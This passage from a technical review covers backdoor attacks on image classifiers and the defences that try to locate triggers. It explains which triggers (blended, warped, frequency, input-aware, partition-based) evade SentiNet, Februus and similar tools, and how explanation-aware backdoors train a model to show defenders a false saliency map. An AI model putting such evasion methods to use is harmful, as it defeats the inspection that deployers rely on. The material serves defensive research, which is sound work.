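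The proof doesn't depend on how the model got its weights, because it treats the model as a fixed function from images to labels. When a mask hides the whole trigger, the masked image is identical to the clean image under the same mask, so even a backdoored model must give both the same label. The proof therefore still holds if the model labels the clean image correctly under every pair of masks.

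- The defender has to compute the certificate on the weights that he will actually use. A certificate for a clean model of the same design is worthless here, because the backdoored model may react differently to masks.
- The trigger has to fit inside the region the masks were built for, with no changes to pixels outside it. Xiang and colleagues' largest CIFAR-10 patch covers 2.4% of the image, so those masks wouldn't be guaranteed to hide a flower covering 6.25%. A picture blended over the whole image or a slight warp can't fit any mask.
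- The masks have to allow for as many triggers as the attacker uses in one image.

Within those limits, the guarantee is broader than SentiNet's test. The proof holds for any pixels in the region, so it also covers small triggers that differ from image to image or work only on certain classes. For a trigger limited to stop signs, the defender should check the certified accuracy on stop signs alone, because the average could be good while accuracy on one class is poor, as happened with the bomb sticker in *BadNets*.

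An attacker who knows the defence could make the trigger a square of the same colour and size as the masks. The model would then classify nearly every masked copy of a clean image as the target class. The guarantee would still hold, since hardly any image outside the target class would meet its condition. But the certified accuracy would be close to zero, and the defender would see this before using the model. Changing the colour of the masks might be enough to fix the problem.

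The guarantee is weak, because as many as 37.9% of attacks could still succeed against a backdoored ImageNet model with a certified accuracy of 62.1%. Februus often cut the attack success rate to under 1%, but those attackers hadn't designed their triggers to evade it.

For patches, real accuracy can be far above the certified figure. *Jedi* (Tarchoun, Ben Khalifa and colleagues, 2023) tested PatchCleanser with only four masks on a ResNet-50 and found that it classified 57% of attacked ImageNet images correctly, while its certified accuracy was 4.9%. The gap is partly because the patch fooled the undefended model only about half the time. A backdoor trigger usually works almost every time it is visible, so the gap would probably be narrower for backdoors. If adding a second mask in even one position changes the label of the copy with the trigger hidden, PatchCleanser discards that copy and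 may return the most common label among the masked copies, which is likely to be the attacker's.

Certified accuracy depends on how well the model classifies masked images, and *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) changes the training to try to raise it. To use this method, someone who bought a finished model would have to retrain it, which may also weaken the backdoor.

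### Finding a patch by its appearance

Other patch defences locate the patch, but most look for image areas that resemble known patches instead of using a saliency map for the predicted class.

In *Segment and Complete*, Liu, Levine and colleagues (2021) trained a network to outline adversarial patches. They first attacked an object detector to make 55,000 images, each with a patch 100 pixels wide, and trained the network to mark the patches. They then trained it on new patches designed to escape it, so that it would be harder to fool.

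A completion step then fills gaps in the outline. If the patch is a square of width s, the defence covers every s by s square that differs from the outline in at most a share γ of s² pixels. The result is guaranteed to contain the whole patch if the outline differs from the patch by no more than that. For example, if the outline is exactly right, s is 100 and γ is 0.1, a square shifted sideways by d pixels differs from the outline in 200d pixels. The limit is 1,000, so the final mask extends five pixels beyond the patch on each side. The guarantee requires this extra margin and, unlike PatchCleanser's, depends on a neural network getting the outline nearly right.

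On COCO, a set of everyday photographs, patches 100 pixels wide lowered the detector's mean average precision, a standard score for object detection, from 49.0% to 14.4%. The defence restored it to 45.0%, or 44.0% when the attacker also targeted the defence, and left precision on clean images at 49.0%. On 138 photographs of real printed patches, the defence reduced the attack success rate from 7.97% (11 photographs) to 2.17% (3 photographs). The attack rarely succeeded even without the defence, so this result provides little evidence about strong physical patches.

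Jedi, the system of Tarchoun and colleagues, measures how unpredictable the pixels are. For each small window of the image, it computes the entropy

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of pixels with value i. A window of one flat colour has an entropy of 0 bits, one split evenly between two colours has 1 bit, and one in which all 256 grey values are equally common has 8. Adversarial patches had an average entropy at least 30% higher than natural images. Jedi keeps the windows above a threshold that it adjusts for each image, uses a small network to complete the shape of the patch, and fills the area with colours from its surroundings.

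Jedi raised accuracy on attacked ImageNet images from 39.3% to 64.3%, compared with 74.1% on clean images. A patch counted as found when its overlap with the mask exceeded 0.5. By that measure, Jedi found 87.2% of patches on ImageNet and 90.7% on Pascal VOC, another set of photographs. *Jujutsu*, which starts from a saliency map, found 10.9% and 19.2%. Tarchoun and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method, but the figures are consistent with Lin and colleagues' finding that saliency maps often outline a trigger badly.

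Jedi is less reliable on patches generated to look like real objects. On street scenes with pedestrians, it located 38.8% of these patches, compared with 73.1% for an older defence that smooths areas with sharp changes between pixels. The localization range of 85.3% to 93.5% in the paper's conclusion excludes this result.

*SpaNN* (Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg, 2025) avoids relying on a single fixed threshold, because an attacker who knows the threshold can aim to stay below it. It sums the feature maps of the network's first convolutional layer and marks the cells above each of 20 thresholds, from 0 to 0.95 of the maximum. At each threshold, it groups neighbouring marked cells into clusters and records the number of marked cells, the number of clusters, and the average and spread of the distances within clusters. A patch changes how these four numbers vary with the threshold, and a small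 network is trained on clean and attacked examples to recognise the change.

The table gives the share of clean and successfully attacked ImageNet images that each detector judged correctly. Guessing would score about 50%. Themis hides areas with dense activity in the first layer and checks whether the label changes, while NAPGuard is an object detector trained to spot patches.

| Patches per image | SpaNN | Themis | Jedi | NAPGuard |
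|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 96.7 | 97.7 | 89.1 | 69.8 |
| Two | 96.6 | 63.9 | 83.0 | 75.8 |
| Four | 97.3 | 57.8 | 80.0 | 88.7 |

Themis assumes an image has a single patch, so if there are two and it hides one, the other still controls the label. TRIM's region test has the same problem with two triggers. SpaNN avoids it by never checking the label, but it flags the image without repairing it.

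Work on patches has continued in 2026 with *STRAP-ViT* (2026), for vision transformers, and *PatchBlock* (2026), for small embedded devices.

### Why a plain sticker may go unnoticed

The main experiments in *Segment and Complete*, Jedi and SpaNN use patches optimised to fool a model, not backdoor triggers. How well these defences would work against triggers therefore has to be inferred, and the example of a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign suggests they might do poorly.

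The note is nearly one flat colour, so its entropy is close to zero and Jedi would miss it. Bunzel, Siwakoti and Klause (2023) detect patches by their edges, assuming that patches have high entropy and a lot of detail, and the note has neither. The network in *Segment and Complete* was trained on patches with no limit on their pixel values. It might react to the note's sharp border, but it was not trained to treat a plain square as dangerous. SpaNN depends on unusual activity in the first layer, whereas Gu and colleagues found the neurons that respond to their stickers in the last convolutional layer.

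Tarchoun and colleagues argue that an attacker can't exploit this weakness. When they forced a patch to have low entropy, it partly evaded Jedi, but its success rate fell from 64% to 8%. They suggest that a patch has to pack a lot of information into a small area to fool the model. That may be true of patches, but a backdoor stores the information in the model's weights. The trigger only has to be recognisable, and a single bright pixel was enough on MNIST. An attacker with a backdoor can therefore use a plain trigger and still succeed more than 90% of the time, as Gu and colleagues did with a yellow square.

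Natural-looking patches already cause this problem. *PAD* (2024) criticises trained segmenters for learning from existing attacks, noise-smoothing defences for missing natural-looking patches, and entropy thresholds for needing prior knowledge of clean images and patches. Its own method assumes that a patch is unrelated to its surroundings. This assumption could carry over to triggers better than texture does, since a flower on a stop sign is also out of place. However, a pair of glasses can be a trigger too, and it isn't out of place on a face.

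There is some evidence against this pessimism. Byrd Victorica and colleagues trained SpaNN's pedestrian version on ordinary noisy patches and tested it on a natural-looking one made by a diffusion model. It judged 90.2% of images correctly, compared with 68.9% for Jedi. So a detector can learn something more general than how its training patches look. But the patch still had to fool an untampered model, and whatever made it effective may also have made it detectable.

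Defences that measure a region's effect should transfer more easily from triggers to patches. NEO, the evolutionary filter and TRIM all check whether hiding a region changes the label, and this check works the same way whether a backdoor or an optimised pattern caused the label. Because of its size limit, TRIM would ignore the toaster patch if the patch covered slightly more than a quarter of the image.

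## Which triggers cannot be found as a region of the image?

A faint pattern spread over the whole image cannot be found as a region because it has no edge to cut along. A yellow sticker can escape a detector that looks for unusual texture, but it is still a small region, and hiding it changes the prediction. A pattern computed for one image may have no effect when SentiNet pastes it onto another. Depending on the trigger, a defense may fail first at finding the region, testing it on other images, or repairing the image.

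A few experiments ran SentiNet or Februus on such triggers and counted the attacks that still succeeded. More often, attack designers published a few Grad-CAM heatmaps that miss the trigger and concluded that the defence would fail. These heatmaps show that localization failed on those images, but not how many attacks would have succeeded.

### Large triggers

A large trigger is still a region of the image, and the heatmap can usually find it. However, the trigger covers so much of the image that hiding it also hides the object.

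The noise control is the first part of SentiNet to fail. Chou and colleagues tested adversarial patches of different sizes on an untampered model. As the patches grew, the average confidence C under the noise fell, as it does for an ordinary close-up. SentiNet caught 98.5% of opaque patches that covered a quarter of the image. When the researchers made the patches more transparent, those covering more than about 35% of the image fell below SentiNet's detection boundary while still fooling the model about 90% of the time.

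In the simplified example of SentiNet's boundary, a region that converts 90 of 100 test images passes only if C is below about 0.17, so the noise has to remove nearly all the model's confidence. Transparency may also help the attacker, because SentiNet copies the pixels as they are. A copied patch with 60% opacity includes 40% of the original picture, which could weaken its effect on new images.

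These patches targeted a model without a backdoor. A backdoored model has learned to respond to its trigger, so the trigger might still work at a higher transparency than the patches did, but the experiment doesn't test this. Chou and colleagues also question whether such a large patch is an attack, since a large enough photograph of a real toaster makes the model output "toaster" too.

As the trigger grows, Februus loses accuracy on the repaired images before it fails to block the attack. Doan and colleagues tested this on German road signs 32 pixels wide, enlarging a Post-it note until it covered 25% of the image (16 by 16 pixels). At that size only 1.93% of the attacks still worked, and none did with smaller notes. But accuracy on the repaired signs began to fall once the note covered more than about 14% of the image (roughly 12 by 12 pixels). It dropped from 96.64% with the original small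 note to 80.61% at 25%.

The car would therefore misread about 19 of 100 signs with the large note, only two of them as the class the attacker chose. The attack mostly fails if the attacker needs the car to read a stop sign as a speed limit, but it partly succeeds if the car only has to miss the stop sign.

Guo and colleagues put Februus's limit at a trigger covering 25% of the image on CIFAR-10 and 50% of the face on VGGFace2. Doan and colleagues report the 25% figure for German road signs and say they saw similar trends on other tasks. The limit probably depends on how much of the object the trigger hides, since a note covering a quarter of a photograph could hide all of a road sign or none of it.

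### Blended triggers

A blended trigger is a picture or pattern that the attacker mixes faintly into the whole image. Abbasi and colleagues trace the idea to Chen and colleagues, who proposed it in 2017 to make triggers less conspicuous. If x is the image, b the pattern and α the opacity, the triggered image is

x′ = (1 − α) · x + α · b

With α = 0.2, a pixel with a brightness of 100 under a white part of the pattern (255) becomes 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 255 = 131. Every pixel changes a little unless it already matches the pattern.

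When a trigger covers the whole image, localization is the first step to fail because there is no region to find. Grad-CAM still marks a hottest area, and Februus still cuts it out. If Februus removes a quarter of a 32-by-32 image, the other 768 of its 1,024 pixels still carry the trigger. The repair may even put some of the pattern back, because the repair network fills the hole using the surrounding pixels, which all contain it.

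Februus might stop a full-image trigger by removing only part of it. Huang and colleagues, who developed Cognitive Distillation, found that about 40% of such a trigger was enough to plant a backdoor, or about 410 pixels on this image. Even if all 256 pixels that Februus cuts were among them, about 154 would remain, more than twice the area of the flower trigger Doan and colleagues used on CIFAR-10. Those pixels would be faint, though, so they might not activate the backdoor.

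SentiNet has a better chance in principle, because it doesn't need the whole trigger. It can catch a sticker from half of it, and pasting a quarter of the pattern onto test images might likewise change the model's prediction on many of them, if the model responds to a piece of the pattern.

### Warped, reflected and frequency-domain triggers

Some triggers add no pattern at all. A warped trigger bends the image slightly, so each pixel takes its value from a point a small distance away:

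x′(i, j) = x(i + u(i, j), j + v(i, j))

Here u and v are the vertical and horizontal shifts, which vary smoothly across the image. If a dark pixel of value 40 lies next to a bright one of value 200, a half-pixel shift produces a value of 120. In a patch of sky where neighbouring pixels are equal, the same shift changes nothing. The best-known attack of this kind is WaNet (Nguyen and Tran, 2021), and Abbasi and colleagues describe its warps as imperceptible.

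Februus cannot cut the trigger out of a warped image without removing the object, because the trigger is the displacement of the object's own edges. Defences that alter the whole image, such as ShrinkPad or DiffPure, have a better chance because they work without locating the trigger.

A reflection trigger is a blended trigger that imitates the faint image reflected in glass. It looks natural because people are used to seeing reflections in photographs.

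A frequency-domain trigger relies on the fact that any image can be written as a sum of waves, from slow changes in brightness to fine detail. The attacker changes the strength of a few waves. In the simplest case, he adds one:

x′(i, j) = x(i, j) + a · cos(2πfj/32)

where f is the number of cycles across a 32-pixel image and a is the wave's height. With a = 4, no pixel changes by more than 4 of the 255 brightness levels, but the wave runs through the whole picture. Cutting out a quarter of the image leaves three quarters of the wave, at the same frequency as before. The faint periodic signal in Huang and colleagues' tests is a trigger of this type.

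A spread-out trigger isn't necessarily less visible. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026) compares the size of the traces different attacks leave in the pixels, the model's internal features and its weights. The scores below are percentile ranks within each dataset, averaged over each attack's configurations, where 0 is the smallest trace.

| Attack | Trigger | Pixels | Features | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
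| BadNets | Patch | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Blend | Blended image | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| WaNet | Warping | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| BppAttack | Colours rounded to fewer levels | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| DFST | Style filter | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.52 |

By this measure, the blended image alters the pixels more than the patch does, because it touches all of them. Rounding the colours barely alters the pixels but changes the model's features almost as much as the patch does. A defender who can read the model's internal values might therefore notice the attack without being able to locate it in the image. These scores measure stealth, so they don't show how often a saliency map would find each trigger.

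### Triggers made for a single image

An input-aware trigger is a pattern that a second network, the generator, computes from the image that will carry it. Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, train the generator to make different patterns for different images, and they also require that a pattern made for one image not work on another. If g(x) is the pattern for image x and T adds a pattern to an image, the backdoored model f should satisfy

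f(T(x, g(x))) = t and f(T(x′, g(x))) = y′

where t is the target class, x′ is any other image and y′ is its true class.

The second condition makes the transplant test fail. SentiNet counts how many images like x′ the model classifies as t once they carry a region of x, and the attacker has trained the model to keep that count low. Even if the heatmap outlined the pattern perfectly, SentiNet would accept the image, just as it accepts the distant bird. A low count therefore doesn't distinguish triggers of this kind from harmless regions, since neither works on other images.

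Chou and colleagues list patches that work only on specific images as a challenge for further study, and suggest that the detector could use the model's neuron activity as well as its predictions. They also list disjoint patches, for which they suggest a finer-grained saliency method.

Februus has no transplant test, so in theory it could remove the pattern, but the heatmap doesn't isolate it. In Nguyen and Tran's Grad-CAM heatmaps of German road signs, the heat sits on the trigger for *BadNets* and two other attacks but spreads out for their own. They attribute this to the model having to match the trigger to the image's content, which makes both equally important to the prediction. The same effect probably weakened Februus against source-class-specific triggers, where the prediction also depends on the face.

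Some measurements support these heatmaps. In Sun and colleagues' tests, Februus let through more than a third of the attacks with image-specific triggers on CIFAR-10, but far fewer on German road signs. Spreading the heat therefore lets many attacks through, but Februus still stops most of them. The patterns are also visible. Nguyen and Tran concede that the patterns look unnatural and say they want to make them harder for people to see.

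An invisible sample-specific trigger is faint and differs from image to image. In *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, the attack worked on 99.5% of ImageNet images with a ResNet-18, and accuracy on clean images was 85.5%. The paper also compares heatmaps for its attack with those for two other attacks adapted to the same network.

| Trigger | Clean accuracy | Attack success | Grad-CAM heatmaps |
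|---|---|---|---|
| Block that can move around the image | 84.4 | 99.8 | Locate the block accurately |
| One noise pattern, reused on every image | 85.5 | 99.9 | Identify the trigger stably |
| Faint pattern, different in each image | 85.5 | 99.5 | Miss the pattern |

The noise pattern in the second row is a universal adversarial perturbation, which normally covers the whole image, yet its heatmaps were stable. This suggests that reusing a trigger makes it easier to detect than its size or visibility does. However, the heatmaps cover only a few examples. A stable heatmap also would not help Februus much if the noise extends beyond the hot area.

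### A visible patch that works on a secret part of one class

Even a visible trigger can defeat the transplant test. *LOTUS* (2024), by Cheng, Tao and colleagues, uses single-colour polygons at the side or in the corner of the image. The attacker picks a victim class, such as aeroplanes, and secretly divides its images into four partitions, each with its own polygon. The model classifies an aeroplane from the first partition as a truck only if the image carries the first polygon.

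The partitions can follow a visible trait, such as a bird's species. The attacker can also group the images by the features a ready-made network extracts, then train a classifier to assign new images to the same groups. People can't easily see what the images in one of these groups have in common, so the rule is hard for a defender to guess.

With ordinary poisoning, the network learns to classify any image containing one of the polygons as a truck. Cheng and colleagues therefore add training images with the wrong polygon and the correct label. The network still often classifies an image as a truck when it has both the right polygon and a wrong one, so they also add correctly labelled images with such pairs. They call the combined method trigger focusing.

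With four polygons there are 15 combinations, 14 of them wrong for any given partition. Trigger focusing trains on only six of the wrong ones: the three other polygons alone and the three pairs that include the right one. The table shows the results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with attack success in per cent. The last column is the Neural Cleanse index, where a value above 2 signals a backdoor.

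| Training | Right polygon | One wrong polygon | Combinations | Neural Cleanse index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary poisoning | 98.80 | 97.86 | 97.88 | 5.338 |
| Adding wrong polygons | 94.20 | 18.95 | 73.88 | 2.161 |
| Trigger focusing | 91.40 | 14.15 | 0.02 | 1.156 |

Combinations of three or four polygons also fail, although the network never trained on them. Across four datasets, the right polygon worked on 89.0% to 96.5% of images. It also worked on 11% to 20% of images from other classes, which the attacker didn't intend.

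Cheng and colleagues cite SentiNet as related work but don't report a test against it. Their CIFAR-10 figures allow a rough estimate. Suppose SentiNet finds the polygon and pastes it onto 100 clean images drawn evenly from the nine classes other than "truck". About 11 show aeroplanes, and fewer than three of those belong to the right partition. The model would label nearly all of those three or so as trucks, along with about one of the other aeroplanes. It would also mislabel up to 13 images from the remaining classes, for a total of about 17. In the simplified example, a small region became suspicious at about 19, so LOTUS would narrowly get past SentiNet. Most of the 17 would come from classes other than aeroplane, and a better-trained attack might reduce that number.

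NEO's paste test, which handles ordinary source-class-specific triggers, would probably fail too. It would paste the polygon onto aeroplanes only, but three quarters of them belong to the wrong partitions. The polygon would change the predicted class of about 34% of the aeroplanes, which is below 47.5%, the lowest threshold that Udeshi and colleagues used for NEO.

However, the polygon should be easy to remove once a defender finds it, because it is compact and *LOTUS* places it where it doesn't cover the object. TRIM would only have to hide the polygon, whether or not it works on other images. Februus would also succeed if its heatmap marked the right corner. It probably wouldn't, because the heatmaps in the appendix to *LOTUS* resemble those of clean images, whereas the heatmaps for BadNets mark the trigger. Localization by Grad-CAM and the transplant test therefore both seem to fail on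 LOTUS.

A defender who can retrain the model may not need to find the trigger. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored VGG-11 networks on 5% of the CIFAR-10 training data. Attack success fell from 99.65% to 2.78% for the input-aware attack, from 98.57% to 1.37% for WaNet and from 99.96% to 2.72% for the invisible sample-specific attack. Clean accuracy dropped by 1.7 to 4 points. Fine-tuning worked less well against LOTUS, whose attack success fell from 93.8% to 46.9%. Cheng and colleagues argue that faint triggers don't survive retraining, but attack success for the ordinary BadNets patch also fell, to 1.74%, so faintness may not be the reason.

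### What a heatmap picture leaves out

Several other attack papers use heatmaps that miss the trigger as their main evidence. *An Invisible Backdoor Attack Based On Semantic Feature* (2024) reports that the heat lies on the main content in both poisoned and clean images, and presents this as resistance to Februus. Februus would cut out part of that content and repaint it. If the trigger is on the main content, the cut might remove it by accident; otherwise it would survive. Telling these cases apart requires measuring the attack success rate after the repair.

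*Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (2024) compares heatmaps from four layers of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers. The heatmaps look alike with and without the trigger, which the paper attributes to the trigger's subtlety. That explanation is doubtful as a general rule, because Yang and colleagues found that saliency methods were no better at finding more visible triggers.

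People also have trouble finding triggers by eye. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) reports a test in which 20 people tried to pick the poisoned image from sets of five, after being told what triggers usually look like. They chose wrongly nearly 80% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. A saliency map, however, responds to what the model uses, and a pattern that people can't see may still dominate the prediction.

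*Prompt Backdoors in Visual Prompt Learning* uses a better procedure. It first checks heatmaps for one ship and one dog to see whether SentiNet suits its setting at all, then measures how many triggers SentiNet misses. SentiNet missed most of the optimised triggers, although these were compact patches that work on many images, the kind of trigger it was designed to find. This is one of the clearest measured failures of SentiNet, whereas the claim that it fails on invisible triggers is based on reasoning and pictures.

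Work from 2025 and 2026 hasn't closed this gap. In a 2025 survey, Abbasi and colleagues conclude that many classical defences work against reusable patches but struggle with input-aware and sample-specific triggers. Recent tests of invisible triggers focus on stealth, and TRIM, one of the few new systems that look for a trigger region, performed worst on triggers fitted to each image.

### Delivering the trigger through a camera

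SentiNet and Februus exclude many of these triggers on purpose. SentiNet assumes an attacker who places an object in front of a camera and can't alter the rest of the image. Februus rules out triggers made of perturbation noise, and describes a sticker covering a quarter of the picture as conspicuous and extremely difficult to use in the real world.

The argument is strongest for warps and faint waves. A car's camera records a stop sign from changing distances and angles and in changing light, then resizes and compresses each frame. A trigger that shifts pixels by half a pixel or changes brightness by four levels would have to survive all these variations, many of which are larger than the trigger itself. Input-aware triggers are also hard to put on a sign, because the generator computes the pattern from the finished image, and the attacker doesn't know in advance which image the camera will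 take.

Abbasi and colleagues summarise real-world tests of visible triggers such as sunglasses, stickers, T-shirts and Post-it notes. These worked well under many conditions but were sensitive to placement, viewpoint and image quality. Fainter triggers would tolerate less of this variation. However, the attack results above come from triggers added to image files, so they don't measure how many would fail in front of a camera.

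Reflections are a partial exception, since a pane of glass could produce one in a real scene. The attacker would have to control what the glass reflects, which seems easier at a shop window than on a road.

The camera argument doesn't apply when the attacker controls the file. Someone who uploads a passport photograph to a website can first warp it, add a wave pattern, or run it through a generator. So can an attacker who has broken into the software between the camera and the classifier. A service that accepts uploads should therefore not rely on SentiNet or Februus against these triggers. The owner of a door camera has more reason to rely on them.

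LOTUS is the hardest case for the camera argument because an attacker could print its polygons, which are ordinary coloured patches. If the partitions depend on hidden features, the attacker would have to photograph the object, run their own classifier on the photo and hope that the victim's camera produces an image in the same partition. If the partitions depend on something visible, such as a bird's species, the attacker can tell which polygon to use by looking.

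## Can an attacker who knows the defence keep the trigger out of the saliency map?

An attacker who trains the model can keep even a plain sticker out of the saliency map by teaching the model to produce a harmless-looking heatmap whenever the sticker appears, so the trigger doesn't need to be faint or image-specific. When researchers built such a model, Februus let through at least 99.9% of the attacks, and SentiNet's masks missed the trigger almost completely. An attacker who can change only the image has a much harder task, and SentiNet's own heatmap tests covered only this weaker attacker.

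### The claim that an effective trigger must be salient

The SentiNet and Februus papers both argue that a trigger appears on the heatmap because of the same influence that makes it work, so an attacker who makes it less visible there should also weaken the attack. Chou and colleagues add that SentiNet works better against stronger attacks, because these fall farther outside the curve around clean images. Doan and colleagues write that the strong bias a trigger creates "will inevitably leak information".

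A trigger must influence the score, but a saliency map only estimates where that influence comes from. An attacker can try to distort the map without changing the trigger's influence.

### SentiNet's heatmap tests

Chou and colleagues tried three ways to mislead Grad-CAM on a clean VGG-16 classifier. They first added noise to a whole image and adjusted it until the heatmap looked the same as that of an image with a patch. An attacker who can change the whole image can therefore steer Grad-CAM precisely, but SentiNet is designed for attackers who control only a small region.

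When the noise was confined to a small region, the heat stayed near it, so on this model a patch couldn't move the Grad-CAM peak to a distant part of the image. Noise in the bottom right corner could reproduce a heatmap that peaked there, but noise in the top left corner couldn't.

In their last test, Chou and colleagues optimised patches both to fool the model and to minimise the Grad-CAM output, varying the weight of each goal. For each weighting, they made 40 patches and pasted each onto 100 images. Patches that did better on one goal did worse on the other. At the best weighting, the patches met both goals only about 10% of the time, whereas the ordinary toaster patch fooled the same model on about 85% of images.

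The 10% may overstate how often the attacker would evade detection, because a patch counted as hidden if its overlap with the heatmap region was below 0.5, and SentiNet can often catch a trigger from a part of it. But the test used only one optimisation method, and a more determined attacker might do better.

Chou and colleagues also considered two attacks on the class proposals, but didn't run either. A patch could contain a part that the model recognises as another class, so that SentiNet subtracts that part from the mask. They think such a patch would be very hard to compute for a finished model. A backdoor attacker could train the model to recognise the part as another class, but this might not help, because SentiNet also tests the mask before subtraction.

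The other attack tries to make selective search return many tiny segments, so that SentiNet subtracts nothing and the mask stays too large. Chou and colleagues inspected the algorithm and concluded that an attacker limited to a small region of the image probably can't do this. They advise against replacing selective search with a neural network, because Tramèr and colleagues showed that an attacker can fully control the position and size of the segments such a network returns. Using the region proposal network inside Faster R-CNN would save SentiNet nearly two seconds per image, but it could make this attack possible.

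### Teaching the model to react to the inert pattern

An attacker who controls training can also attack the noise control instead of the heatmap. Chou and colleagues describe an attacker who trains the model to classify the inert pattern as the target class.

They say little about why this would hide the trigger, but the boundary suggests a possible explanation. If the model is confident whenever its input contains noise, clean images with large objects, such as the dog that fills its photograph, get a high average confidence C as well as a high conversion share F. The defender fits the curve to these clean images, so the curve reaches into the top right corner, where triggers would normally stand out. Training the model to lose confidence on noise could also work, because C would then be low for every region and a small sticker would score like a close-up of a dog.

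Chou and colleagues didn't test the attack. They argue that the defender picks the pattern after the attacker has finished training, and can check whether it affects the model before using it. On the trojaned face model, a checkerboard caught as many attacks as random noise did, and raised two false alarms in 400 benign images where noise raised one. The defender can therefore switch patterns with little loss of accuracy.

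### Februus's test on a backdoored model

Doan and colleagues assume the attacker fully controls training, so they trained a backdoored model to lower its own Grad-CAM score. Accuracy and attack success both fell, and the model's average confidence dropped below 20%. Noise large enough to mislead Grad-CAM also disabled the trigger.

These results seem to confirm that a trigger can't be both effective and hidden. A user who measures accuracy before accepting a model might also reject this one. But the experiment only tried lowering the heatmap, not changing it in other ways.

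### Backdoors that also control the heatmap

*Disguising Attacks with Explanation-Aware Backdoors* (Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger, 2023) describes models trained so that one trigger changes both the prediction and the heatmap. It is the published version of *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning*, whose tests of ordinary backdoors provided comparison figures for SentiNet and Februus. Viering and colleagues had already altered Grad-CAM heatmaps by changing a network's weights, according to the survey *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023).

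Noppel and colleagues start with a well-trained classifier and train it further on clean and triggered images. The training penalises wrong labels, as in any backdoor attack, and also penalises any difference between the model's heatmap and the one the attacker wants. In the version they call full disguise, the attacker wants a triggered image to get the heatmap the original model gave for the same image without the trigger. The backdoored model then labels a photograph of a dog with a white square in the corner "automobile", while its heatmap still marks the dog's head.

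In the red-herring version, the heatmap shows a pattern the attacker chose, such as a square or a random blur. A defender who saw the same blur on many images might become suspicious. Full disguise gives each image its own plausible heatmap.

They tested three saliency methods on CIFAR-10 with a 20-layer ResNet and a trigger 4 pixels wide. The methods were plain gradients, Grad-CAM, and a propagation method, which passes the class score back through the network layer by layer while keeping its total constant. The original model's accuracy was 91.9%. The table shows accuracy and attack success, in per cent, for full disguise.

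| Saliency method that the attacker targeted | Clean accuracy | Attack success | Difference from the original heatmap, triggered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 91.6 | 100.0 | 0.612 |
| Grad-CAM | 91.3 | 99.9 | 0.113 |
| Propagation | 90.9 | 99.8 | 0.121 |

The last column is the mean squared difference between two heatmaps, each rescaled to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. This equals 2(1 − r), where r is the correlation between them, so identical heatmaps score 0, unrelated ones score about 2, and the Grad-CAM figure corresponds to a correlation of about 0.94. Plain gradients were the hardest to manipulate because their heatmaps consist of scattered specks.

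The disguise lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by at most one point. On German road signs, the Grad-CAM version lowered accuracy from 98.4% to 97.2%, and every attack worked. A user who judges a model only by its accuracy would probably not notice anything wrong.

### How the heat can move away from the trigger

The value in a cell of the Grad-CAM heatmap also depends on parts of the image outside the area the cell covers, because every layer mixes information from neighbouring positions. In a standard 20-layer ResNet, a cell in the last layer can receive information from an entire 32-pixel image.

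The network can therefore detect the white square in an early layer, pass the signal across the image and raise the "automobile" score in the cells over the dog's head. Grad-CAM then correctly marks the cells that raised the score, but the trigger is elsewhere.

An observation in a preprint by Noppel and colleagues fits this mechanism, though they don't set it out. When they trained a model to show a false heatmap, the false pattern formed first in the quarter of the image that held the trigger and last in the opposite quarter. When the trigger was faint noise over the whole image, the pattern formed everywhere at about the same time.

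This also suggests why the patches of Chou and colleagues couldn't move the heat in the saliency map. Nobody had trained their VGG-16 to carry a signal across the image, and a patch can only use the connections a trained model already has.

### SentiNet and Februus against a disguised backdoor

Noppel and colleagues trained two disguised models, one with the squared difference between heatmaps and one with the structural similarity index. They ran both defences on these models and on an ordinary backdoor. The SentiNet rows use its usual 15% cut-off.

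| Measure | Ordinary backdoor | Disguised, squared difference | Disguised, structural similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap of SentiNet's mask and the trigger | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.009 |
| Accuracy in separating triggered from clean images | 99.4% | 61.2% | 65.0% |
| Attack success before Februus | 100% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Attack success after Februus | 6.3% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Clean accuracy before Februus | 92.5% | 91.4% | 91.9% |
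| Clean accuracy after Februus | 85.6% | 84.0% | 84.7% |

Guessing would be right for 50% of the images. The classifier behind the second row had seen triggered images, as in the preprint's test, so SentiNet would probably do no better than 65% in use. SentiNet's paste test is sound, but the mask contains a piece of the dog, and pasting that piece onto other images doesn't make the backdoored model classify them as automobiles.

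Februus is worse than no defence here. It removes and repaints part of the dog but leaves the trigger square in the corner, and it still lowers accuracy on clean images by about seven points.

The experiments cover small images and one fixed trigger. In a photograph 224 pixels wide, the signal would have to travel farther, and hiding the trigger from the saliency map might reduce accuracy more.

### Why Doan and colleagues got the opposite result

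Doan and colleagues trained their models to produce saliency maps with less heat, while Noppel and colleagues trained theirs to produce the same heat in another place.

In networks that end by averaging each feature map, as ResNets do, the total heat is tied directly to the class score. Using the earlier symbols, and leaving out the final ReLU,

Σᵢ Σⱼ Σₖ αₖ · Aₖ(i, j) = y − b

where b is a constant that the last layer adds to the score. Training such a model to reduce the heat therefore also reduces the score of the class that the attacker wants. In the small example with four cells, the heat was 2 in the bottom right and 0 elsewhere. Lowering the 2 to 0 takes 2 off the score, whereas moving it to the top left leaves the score unchanged.

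Noppel and colleagues also ignore the overall level of heat when they compare heatmaps, because they rescale each one first. The model can therefore remain highly confident, and in their published examples it gives the target class a score of 1.000 on triggered images. Most of Doan and colleagues' networks end in several fully connected layers, where the link between heat and score is looser, but lowering the heat probably conflicts with the attack there too. Chou and colleagues had the same conflict when they optimised patches to shrink the heatmap.

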